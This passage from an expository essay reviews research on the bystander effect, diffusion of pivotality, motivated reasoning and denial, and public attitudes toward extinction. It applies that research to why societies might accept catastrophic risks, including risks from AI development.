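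The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think the others do not. Each person is uneasy but tries to look calm, sees that the others look calm too, and concludes that the smoke is probably harmless. The results with the confederates fit this explanation. Participants placed with confederates reported the smoke least often, even though they could see that nobody else was reporting it and so could not assume that someone was already dealing with it.

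Fear of looking foolish could have the same effect. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, model a person who enjoys approval if nobody objects to their stepping in, but feels embarrassed if anyone does. If embarrassment hurts twice as much as approval pleases, the person acts only when the chance of an objection is below one in three. Suppose each onlooker has a 15 percent chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 28 percent with two onlookers and 39 percent with three, so the person acts in front of two onlookers but not three. The model shows that embarrassment could be enough to stop people from stepping in, but not that it stopped Latané and Darley's participants.

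### Leaving it to the others

In a second experiment, the participants could not see anyone else's face. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student in a separate room to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them the speaker began to choke and beg for help, as if having a seizure. The students had been told how many others were listening but did not know what those others were doing.

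| Other listeners | Students who responded before the fit ended | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each listener's chance of responding and n is the number of listeners.

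These students could not have been misled by other people's calm. Darley and Latané suggest an explanation called diffusion of responsibility, in which each student felt less responsible because others could also help, expected less blame for doing nothing, and could suppose that someone else had already gone for help. The students who did not respond were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right.

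Students who knew that others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the results show that it had. People who stay silent about a danger may be just as unaware of this influence, so their own explanations are weak evidence against it. However, some students may have doubted the emergency. Afterwards, 20 of 65 ticked a statement that they had thought the fit must be fake, though the researchers judged that almost everyone had believed it was real.

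The two mechanisms need different remedies. People who underestimated the danger because others looked calm should be more likely to act once they learn that others are worried too, but people who are leaving the job to others may conclude from the same news that someone else will act.

### When more bystanders help

In the seizure experiment, each student was less likely to respond when others were listening, but the victim's chance of getting help before the fit ended hardly changed because more people could respond. Help came later in larger groups, however. By 45 seconds, there was about a 50 percent chance that a lone listener had responded, but no chance that anyone in a group of five had.

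Help can be more likely from a crowd than from one person, even though each member of the crowd is less likely to give it. Suppose a person has a 50 percent chance of helping when alone but only a 20 percent chance in a crowd of ten. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 89 percent. The crowd is less likely to help than the lone bystander only if each person's chance falls below about 7 percent, or if people copy one another's inaction, as they seem to have done in the smoky room.

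Game theory's predictions are more pessimistic. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one person makes a sacrifice. If the sacrifice is a fifth as large as the benefit to each person, then in the standard solution each of two people volunteers 80 percent of the time, so someone volunteers in 96 percent of cases. With ten people, each volunteers only 16 percent of the time, and someone volunteers in 83 percent of cases. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments usually confirm that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but typically don't confirm that larger groups end up without a volunteer more often.

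Research on real and simulated emergencies has also revised the early view that crowds are passive. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others made people less likely to help by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, which people recognise more quickly as emergencies, and when the other bystanders were genuine participants rather than passive confederates. Experiments with confederates therefore probably exaggerate the effect in ordinary groups.

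Darley and Latané had begun their research after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when a newspaper reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing. Later researchers questioned that report, and security cameras now give a better record of public violence. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) studied footage of 219 conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by about 1.1. The study counted even a calming gesture as intervention, and it did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a larger crowd.

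Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019), in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, used footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen to test how the number of bystanders affects whether each one intervenes. They expected each person to be more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present, because the situations were dangerous, but found the opposite. Still, at least one person intervened in 85 percent of the assaults. That figure includes people who joined the fight, although most of those who intervened only tried to calm it.

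*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers this footage, concludes that getting bystanders to act is not the main problem in serious emergencies. But *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that these rates do not show which interventions work. The advantage of numbers also depends on one helper being enough. If five of the ten people in the earlier example had to act together to succeed, their chance of success would be 3 percent instead of 89.

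### Killing mice, alone and in groups

Larger groups become a disadvantage when one member's act is enough to cause the harm. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to have healthy young mice gassed. The participants first watched a video of such a killing. Some then decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, without knowing what the rest chose. Everyone who chose the money received it, but if even one member of a group chose it, all eight mice died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

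In a second version, participants could take €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if all eight refused the €10.

| Choice | Took the money alone | Took the money in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| €10 or the life of the mice | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| €10 or a donation to the charity | 39.7% | 58.3% |

Every group killed its mice, and no group in the second version made the donation. The decision rule explains most of this. If each of eight people has a 46 percent chance of taking the money, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.7 percent, so nearly all the mice would have died even if being in a group had changed nobody's behaviour. The evidence that being in a group did change behaviour is the rise of about 13 percentage points in the first version and 19 in the second.

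Falk and colleagues attribute the rise to participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would be pivotal. A refusal saved the mice only if the other seven also refused, and participants who thought this likely were less willing to take the money. About half of them put the chance at 10 percent or less. Even 10 percent was too high, because the participants' actual choices imply a chance of about 0.2 percent.

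Participants stated these beliefs after choosing, so those who had taken the money had a motive to call refusal useless. As a check, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved observers of the charity version, whose guesses were about the same on average. This makes a large general bias unlikely, but takers could still have guessed too low and refusers too high, with the errors canceling out in the average.

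Better evidence comes from groups in which people chose one after another, knowing what earlier members had done. About 32 percent took the money while the donation could still be saved, compared with about 95 percent once someone had destroyed it.

Some people seek uncertainty about whether they are doing harm. An earlier version of the study, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2016), let participants choose any probability of killing a mouse and paid them 20 cents for each percentage point. More than 30 percent chose a value between 0 and 100. They also took longer to decide, which suggests that they felt torn. Giving one member of a firing squad a blank cartridge offers the squad a similar comfort. A project that might kill people, but probably will not, may offer the same comfort to everyone who works on it.

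### When "someone else will" is true

The replacement argument was true for participants who knew that an earlier member had destroyed the donation. It was also true for everyone in the charity groups that chose simultaneously, though they could not know it. At most six of the eight members in each of these groups refused, so no single person could have saved the donation by choosing differently. Yet together, the members of each group cost the charity €120.

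The expectation that someone else will take the money can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a woman would mind the death of eight mice as much as losing €50. Deciding alone, she refuses €10 to kill them. In a group of eight, where one acceptance is enough to kill all the mice, she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the other seven will all refuse. Her own refusal would prevent an expected loss of €5, so she takes the €10. People who expect her to do so have less reason to refuse.

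Falk and colleagues estimated how much participants minded the deaths and how many would refuse on principle. Their estimates imply the chain below, where each row starts from the previous row's share of takers.

| Share of the others expected to take the money | Chance that all seven refuse | Share of people who then take it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9% |
| 9% | 52% | 22% |
| 22% | 17% | 55% |
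| 55% | 0.4% | 86% |

People mind the killing as much in the last row as in the first, and the rows differ only in what people expect of others. The exact figures depend on the researchers' assumption that how much people mind killing is unrelated to what they expect of others. But the direction fits the charity experiment, where the share of people who took the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in a second round, after they learned that their group had lost the donation. The share barely changed among people deciding alone.

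### Replies to the argument

One reply is that even if only results matter, a small chance of making a difference still counts. Refusing in a group of eight saves eight mice if the other seven also refuse. If the chance of that is 12.5 percent, refusing saves one mouse on average, the same as for someone deciding alone. A participant who is 80 percent sure that at least one of the others won't refuse would save 1.6 mice on average by refusing, and so has more reason to refuse than someone deciding alone. This reply fails when the chance that all the others refuse is close to zero, as it was for these participants.

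Followers of Immanuel Kant reject the calculation. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, so a person who could not want everyone to kill for €10 should refuse even if refusing is useless. In both versions, about 18 percent of participants who thought their choice could not change the outcome refused anyway. If all eight members of a group had done the same, the mice would have lived. Critics can answer that a lone refusal does nothing for the mice and gives up money that could do good elsewhere.

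A third reply, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, is that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. This explains how eight people can share the blame for a loss that none of them could have prevented alone. Andrew Fastow, who helped conceal huge losses as finance chief of the energy company Enron, seems to have accepted this. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". But a defender of the argument can accept a share of the blame and still ask what good refusing would do.

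A stronger version of the argument holds that whoever took one's place would behave worse. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would happily do so with fewer scruples. Some AI developers reason similarly about their rivals. If the claim is true, going ahead does some good, which doesn't follow from "it makes no difference". But the claim requires evidence that a replacement is ready and would behave worse. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often excuses.

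Both versions treat other people's choices as fixed. When participants in the charity experiment chose in turn, 17 of the 30 who went first refused the money in the first round, and two of their groups saved the donation. Two in 17 is about 12 percent, far above the 0.2 percent for people who chose at the same time, though two successes are too few for a precise estimate. Later members could see that the donation had survived so far, which gave them a reason to refuse too. A person who refuses early and publicly is therefore harder to replace than one who refuses in secret.

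### Dangers without a visible victim

The evidence that danger makes bystanders act comes from danger they can see. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Lindegaard and colleagues report that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when the people in a conflict showed aggression than when they did not. More intense aggression made no further difference. A slow danger whose existence experts dispute may never become that visible, which makes it more like smoke that might be harmless than like a street fight. Ng and Clifton note that the bystander effect is most common in ambiguous situations without physical danger, where people mainly risk disapproval. Someone who warns of extinction decades ahead also risks disapproval.

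But people in a waiting room have only minutes to decide, while a society facing a slow danger has years in which to ask what others think. Pluralistic ignorance can last that long only if people keep their worries to themselves or don't believe what others tell them, and researchers can use surveys to check whether people misjudge one another's views. Diffusion of responsibility could last longer, since people can learn that millions of others are worried and still not know whose job it is to act. In the Copenhagen footage, whether people intervened depended more on whether they knew someone in the conflict than on how many bystanders there were, and people may have no such ties to the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened.

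The mouse experiment is most relevant to people who could help to build something dangerous, because one willing participant was enough to cause the harm. But the participants risked nothing by taking the money, whereas an engineer who helps to cause extinction dies too. That should make her more reluctant, unless she is certain that someone else would do the same work equally dangerously. In that case her own survival doesn't affect her choice, just as the shared catastrophe doesn't affect the choice in Tan's model of a race.

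## Research on denial and motivated reasoning

An engineer who keeps building something that might kill her can tell herself that somebody else would build it anyway, or she can persuade herself that it is safe. Psychologists and economists have studied how people talk themselves out of believing in a danger, and when a whole group will do so. If this is common, a society that wants to survive may hear good warnings and still take the risk because its members have explained the warnings away.

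### Reaching the conclusion one wants

The standard account of motivated reasoning is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People who want something to be true search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts. But Kunda writes that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and if they fail, they accept the unwelcome conclusion.

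Evidence probably does little to limit motivated reasoning when the danger is extinction. Someone who wants to believe that an old type of reactor is safe has to explain away decades of accident records. A technology that nobody has built yet has no such records, and experts disagree about it, so someone who hopes it is safe can usually find respectable arguments that it is.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The men showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the health risks as serious.

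Kunda compared women with men to answer the objection that prior beliefs, rather than wishful thinking, could explain why people reject unwelcome evidence. An older study had found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by an official report on the dangers of smoking. But the smokers may already have believed that smoking was fairly safe, and people reasonably doubt reports that contradict what they think they know. Men and women presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine before reading the article, but only the women had a reason to want it to be wrong.

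Prior beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation for the results of an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They chose 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about one study which found that the penalty deters crime and another which found that it doesn't. Both sides found more fault with the study that contradicted them, and both ended up with more extreme views than before.

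A student could criticise the unwelcome study without any wishful thinking. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the penalty deters crime. She also thinks that half of all studies are sound and reach the right answer, and that the rest are flawed and equally likely to reach either answer. On these assumptions, a study that finds no deterrent effect has an 83 percent chance of being flawed, compared with 36 percent for a study that finds one. She is therefore right to be more suspicious of the first result. But two studies with opposite results should cancel out and leave her 90 percent sure. The simple version of the objection explains the students' criticisms but not why their views became more extreme.

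Kunda also notes that students on both sides moved towards the conclusion of the first study they read, until the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms and replies. People may therefore need someone to give them counterarguments before they can dismiss a warning.

In several experiments that Kunda reviews, participants showed less bias if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Learning this afterwards did not reduce bias. An inquiry announced after a minister has approved a project may therefore not reduce bias in that decision, because the minister has already formed a view.

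### Believing that a dangerous job is safe

Economists have treated self-deception as something people do when it benefits them. George Akerlof and William Dickens gave the classic model in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they do. As FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) recounts, the workers in the model take a job in a hazardous industry because it pays well. Once they have it, they would rather not be afraid every day, so they come to believe that it is safe. But they still believe this when better protection becomes available.

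Suppose a year of fear is as bad for a worker as losing $1,000. Next year he will be able to buy a $300 device that removes a danger that would otherwise cost him $900 on average. If he faces the truth, he spends a year in fear and then buys the device, for a total loss equivalent to $1,300. If he convinces himself that the job is safe, he avoids the fear but doesn't buy the device, and loses $900 on average. Self-deception is therefore the better choice for him. If the fear were only as bad as losing $500, he would face the truth, because his total loss would then be equivalent to $800.

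Akerlof and Dickens use the model to defend safety laws. If the law required the device, the self-deceived worker would pay $300 instead of losing $900, and he could go on feeling safe.

*Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites Viscusi's earlier finding that workers in more dangerous industries perceived more danger, and that those who perceived it earned extra pay. This counts against the idea that workers in dangerous jobs generally think their jobs are safe. However, workers could know which industries are more dangerous and still underestimate the danger in all of them.

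The model suggests that denial should be easier when a danger threatens everyone. The worker's mistake harms him because he goes without the device. A citizen who wrongly thinks that humanity is safe has almost no influence on the risk, so her mistake does her almost no harm, and even a little comfort outweighs it. A head of government has much more influence and should be more careful about the truth, unless his career also depends on the project.

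### When denial spreads

Whereas Akerlof and Dickens model a single worker's self-deception, *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) examines how one person's denial affects other people's. In the model, everyone in a group receives the same news about a shared project. They care about the outcome, and they also feel hope or dread while they wait for it. When the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop, or suppress it and carry on. Nobody learns from what the others believe, unlike in the smoke-filled room experiment, where people seem to have taken one another's calm as evidence.

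Bénabou finds that denial spreads when other people's denial makes the truth worse to face, and is self-limiting when their denial makes the truth easier to face. He calls this the principle of Mutually Assured Delusion. The following example is simplified from his equations.

Five partners can each join a project at a cost of 1. If the project is good, each person who joins adds 2 to everyone's result, so each partner gains 10 if all five join. A person's hope or dread is worth half the result he expects. Suppressing bad news takes effort worth 4, but a partner who does it fully believes that the project is good. He joins, expects 10 and enjoys hope worth 5.

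The partners then get bad news about the project. In one case, the project is harmful, and each person who joins lowers everyone's result by 2. In the other, it is disappointing but still useful, and each person who joins raises everyone's result by 0.4, which is too little for a partner who knows the truth to join.

| What the other four do | Harmful project: accept the news | Harmful project: deny it | Useful project: accept the news | Useful project: deny it |
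|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the news and stop | 0 | −2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Deny the news and join | −12 | −10 | +2.4 | +2 |

Suppose five partners receive news that their project is harmful. If the other four stop, a partner who accepts the news has nothing to dread. If they continue, they do him 8 units of harm, and knowing this adds 4 units of dread. Denying the news replaces that dread with 5 units of hope, which is worth more to him than the effort and the extra harm. Each partner therefore does best to copy the others. All five may accept the news and lose nothing, or all five may deny it and end at −10, even though their wishes and information are the same in both cases.

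With the useful project, the others' optimism improves what a realist can look forward to. Each partner does best to deny the news only if the others accept it, so denial cannot spread to the whole group.

A shared extinction risk resembles the harmful project, because the more people carry on, the more frightening the truth becomes. Nobody can escape such a risk by leaving. Bénabou expects collective denial to be most likely where people cannot leave and have little individual power over the outcome, and he gives global warming as an example.

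Worse news can strengthen a group's denial. If the harmful project would cost the partners twice as much, a partner surrounded by deniers would gain 4 instead of 2 by joining them in denial, while a partner surrounded by realists would lose 4 instead of 2 by denying the news. Both denial and realism would become harder to abandon. In Bénabou's full model, people sometimes stop denying the news when it gets bad enough, but if their fates are closely tied, worse news can push a realistic group into denial.

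The explanation works only if people feel a good deal of hope or dread. If these feelings counted for a tenth of the expected result instead of half, accepting the news would be the better choice whatever the others did. Distant and abstract dangers often arouse little fear, as the experiments on delayed shocks suggest, so people have little dread to escape. Denial of this kind therefore seems more likely among people who often think about the danger, such as those who work on the project, than among a public that rarely does. Bénabou adds that subordinates in a hierarchy tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because the leaders' decisions affect them more than their own decisions affect the leaders.

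The financial crisis of 2008 offers some evidence from real organisations. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of managers who turned mortgages into securities. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell when prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they were probably not hiding a danger they recognised. But it is hard to tell from the study whether they believed prices would rise because they wanted to, since they may have just worked for years in offices where everyone used the same optimistic forecasts.

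### Fear of death

One school of psychology traces denial to the fear of death. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that people cannot bear to know that they will die, and that they cope by taking part in a culture that gives their lives lasting meaning. Psychologists developed this idea into terror management theory, which predicts that people who have just thought about their own death will defend their culture's values more strongly.

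If the theory is right, warnings of extinction could make a race harder to stop, because frightened citizens might support their country more fiercely against its rivals.

Researchers usually test terror management theory by asking some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. In a 1994 study by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had thought about death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticized it. Hundreds of experiments followed, and many reported large effects.

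*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat the 1994 study at 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. About half the laboratories designed their own version, while the others followed a procedure developed with experts on the theory, including some of Greenberg's co-authors. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 of a standard deviation, and the margin of error included zero.

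Three defenders of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, replied that the team had departed from its published plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 participants in each condition at every laboratory, and they found a significant effect when they left out the laboratories with fewer. Pyszczynski co-wrote the 1994 study.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 rules for whom to include. Some rules kept only white participants born in the United States, or only those who identified strongly with the country, because the original researchers thought the effect might appear only in these groups. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. The defenders' result therefore depends on whom they included, and others could reasonably choose differently.

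Timing may also have affected the results. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and one of the original authors had said they would not run the study then. But *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failed replications, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States.

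Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found across 22 laboratories in 11 countries that people who had written about their own death produced more death-related words in a word puzzle. They did not test whether writing about death made anyone more patriotic. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed at least 643 studies of the central prediction of terror management theory and concluded that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that the same review may mean the end of the theory.

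The usual experiments measure how people judge essays or leaders after thinking about their own death, not whether people underestimate a danger that threatens everyone. Even reliable results would therefore give little support to the claim that societies risk extinction because they cannot face death.

### The fact, its implications and one's own part

People can also accept that a danger exists and still avoid dealing with it. The sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied how people respond to atrocities, distinguished several kinds of denial in *States of Denial* (2001). In literal denial, people reject the fact itself. In interpretive denial, they accept the fact but give it a milder meaning. In implicatory denial, they accept both the fact and its meaning but deny that they need to act on it.

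A scientist on a dangerous project might deny that it could kill everyone. She might accept that it could but see no reason to change the schedule, which denies the implications. Or she might agree that someone should slow down but insist that her own laboratory is not the problem, which denies her part in it. A survey that measures only how likely people think extinction is would not detect the last two kinds of denial, because she could give a high estimate and carry on as before.

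*The climate dissonance theory* (Steurer, 2021) applies a similar scheme to global warming. Steurer argues that few people still deny the problem or its human cause, but many deny its effects, their own responsibility ("China is to blame") or its urgency ("we have until 2050"). Others accept all of this but push the subject out of their minds, or settle for symbolic measures that make them feel that enough is being done. Steurer also blames the oil industry, whose campaigns gave people excuses they were glad to accept. This fits Kunda's observation about students who needed a list of criticisms.

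His most striking example is Robert Walker, a Republican congressman who told a 1982 hearing on carbon dioxide that "the research is clear" and called for action. In 2016, as an adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, Walker claimed that half the world's climatologists doubted that humans were changing the climate. The scientific evidence for human influence had grown since 1982, so new evidence is unlikely to explain why he changed his position. But his party had changed its position too, and he may have been following it, or saying what was useful, without fearing the truth.

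Steurer does not test his interpretation against other explanations. People who understand global warming may still drive large cars because they face a collective action problem, without deceiving themselves. Steurer also considers climate change unlikely to threaten human existence soon, so even if his interpretation is right, his example concerns a catastrophe other than extinction.

### Accusing the other side

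The main objection to explaining people's views as denial is that anyone can do it to anyone. If a critic calls a man's optimism denial and he disagrees, the critic can treat his disagreement as more denial. The online essay *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* offers several invented characters, including a scientist called Joep, who dismisses the danger from AI because he learned to cope with an unloving mother by denying his pain. The essay acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for his position but leaves them aside. A sceptic could just as easily invent a scientist who fears AI because an anxious father taught him to expect disaster.

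People who warn of extinction have motives too. Warnings can bring attention, research money and a sense of importance, and some critics suspect AI companies of using them as marketing. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent a catastrophe may find it painful to conclude that the danger was small. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaints about how effective altruism, a movement that prioritizes preventing extinction, influences research and regulation. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity.

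Her answer suggests that such disputes are better settled by examining the arguments themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the investor Marc Andreessen's case against fears of extinction from AI. Andreessen argues that these fears cannot be tested, and that they depend on the idea of a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. He has money in AI, but that does not determine whether either claim is true. A critic can answer the second claim, for example, by asking whether a very capable machine would also have to share human aims.

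Motives still matter to people who cannot judge the arguments themselves and must decide whom to trust. They also matter to anyone who wants to know why a society took a risk, but showing that someone had a motive for a belief is not enough to explain the decision, because nearly everyone has a motive for what they believe.

### Telling denial from honest disagreement

Researchers can test for motivated belief by randomly assigning people a stake in an outcome. Bénabou cites an experiment by Mayraz in which some participants would gain from a high future price and others from a low one. Their predictions differed according to which price would benefit them, even though they also earned money for accuracy. Because the assignment was random, prior beliefs cannot explain the difference.

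Another sign of motivated reasoning is an uneven response to good and bad news. In experiments by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, participants gradually learned how they ranked in intelligence and, in Eil and Rao's study, also in attractiveness. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news but came closer to the correct adjustment after good news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. When the rank was assigned at random and reflected nothing about the person, the bias disappeared.

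Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, applied this approach to a shared danger, climate change. They randomly assigned 4,000 American adults to groups. Some could keep $20 for themselves, while others could only divide it between organisations that fight climate change. People who kept the money had a reason to tell themselves that humans were not to blame for warming. Contrary to their predictions, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found no evidence that this changed what people believed. Twenty dollars may be too little to change a belief that people have held for years, and someone with a career in the oil industry has much more at stake. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that denial explains inaction wherever people have a motive for it.

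Bets could show whether people mean what they say about the risk of extinction. Nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so the person who expects it would have to be paid first. Ignoring interest, someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to take $100 now and repay up to $200 at the end of that period if humanity survives. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible should be glad to lend on those terms. But such a bet tests only whether people are sincere, and sincere people can still deceive themselves. The mortgage managers may have done so, even though they in effect bet on their beliefs by buying houses.

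Most of the available evidence on motivated reasoning about AI compares people who chose their own jobs. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which 25 percent of AI researchers in industry and 20 percent of the British public thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data. Academic researchers answered much as the public did. Self-interest would predict this difference, but the difference is small and the question was not about extinction. People who already held this view may also have been more willing to work for a company.

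Ignorance is another possible explanation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. The unworried experts may never have encountered these arguments, or they may have avoided them because they found them uncomfortable or ignored them because they found them foolish. Showing the arguments to a random half of such a group would help separate these explanations, since people who only lacked information should become more worried.

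Newer studies of motivated reasoning about AI do not yet fill the gap. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, a study from Germany, examines how citizens interpret statistics about governments' use of AI. It describes motivated reasoning as existing beliefs interfering with a correct reading of the evidence, which leaves open whether people want those beliefs to be true. Meier et al. (2026) deliberately look only at whether people underestimate or deny the risks of AI, so their study cannot show whether others exaggerate them.

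A better test would ask the same computer scientists to estimate extinction risk before they applied for jobs and again after some had joined AI companies and received shares. Researchers could then see whether the estimates fell more among those who received shares. They would also need to check what each group had learned between the two surveys, because people inside a company may see evidence of safety or danger that outsiders do not.

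## Surveys of how people value humanity's survival and how likely they think its end is

A society's willingness to risk extinction is puzzling only if most of its members want humanity to survive and many think it is in danger. Psychologists and pollsters have asked people about both.

### How much worse extinction is than near-extinction

Parfit devised the thought experiment behind the main study of how people value humanity's survival. A slightly adapted version compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people agree that the first outcome is best and the third is worst, but they may disagree about whether the step from the first to the second is bigger than the step from the second to the third. The first step involves four times as many deaths, but only the second ends humanity's future.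 Parfit therefore thought the second step was much worse, though he expected most people to disagree.

Schubert and colleagues tested this on about 2,500 people. In an initial group of 183 Americans, 78 percent called extinction bad, and the group rated the need to prevent it at an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Other participants then ranked the three outcomes, and those who gave the expected order also said which step was bigger. The table shows how many chose the step from 80 to 100 percent, meaning they found extinction uniquely bad.

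| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Each participant saw only one version. All the increases over the first row are statistically significant except the American one for infertility.

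Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims. More participants noticed that a species would be lost when they had fewer human deaths to think about. A short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share in both countries. The last version had the largest effect, but it described a future without war, crime or sadness. The Americans in the initial group expected a future only about as good as the present, so the 67 and 77 percent figures show how people value a future most of them don't expect.

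Among people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the plain version in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad without any such prompt.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that these attitudes could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. The attitudes could explain why prevention is a low priority, but not why anyone would be indifferent to it, since someone who thinks extinction is only a little worse than the death of 80 percent of humanity still has strong reason to avoid it. The unprompted answers are closer to Jones's models, which count a shared death as the sum of individual deaths, than to Parfit's view.

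### Feeling for large numbers

Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" to describe how people's feelings fail to grow with the number of victims. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic let participants give some of the $5 they had just earned to a charity that fights hunger. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 from those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened their sympathy for the girl.

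This result has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand participants and found no difference between responses to the girl and to the statistics. Lee and Feeley's 2016 review of many studies had already found only a very small advantage for a single identified victim.

An older experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) suggests a different cause. Participants saw more value in saving 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 than in saving the same number from a camp of 250,000. They responded to the proportion saved as well as the number. If people judge disasters by proportion, extinction should alarm them more than any other disaster, because it kills everyone.

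Numbing could explain the answers to Parfit's question, since 6.4 billion deaths and 8 billion deaths may feel much the same. But someone who simply counted the deaths would also call the first step bigger, so the answers aren't evidence that respondents were numb rather than counting. Schubert and colleagues favour nearly the opposite explanation, that participants felt strongly for the victims. The experiments on numbing also concern distant strangers, whereas extinction would kill the respondents and their families.

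### Dividing money between several dangers

People who want humanity to survive may still spend money guarding against the wrong dangers. Humanity has to survive every danger, so if the dangers are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving danger A and an 80 percent chance of surviving danger B, which makes 40 percent overall. A sum of money could add 5 percentage points to the first chance or 7 to the second. Spending it on A is better, even though it adds fewer points, because it raises the overall chance to 44 percent (0.55 × 0.80), while spending it on B raises it to 43.5 percent (0.50 × 0.87). Extra safety against one danger helps only if humanity survives the other, and humanity is more likely to survive B than A.

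In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give a more extreme example, in which raising one chance of survival from 4 to 9 percent does more good than raising another from 40 to 80 percent. They asked Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three dangers, and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who passed an attention and comprehension check.

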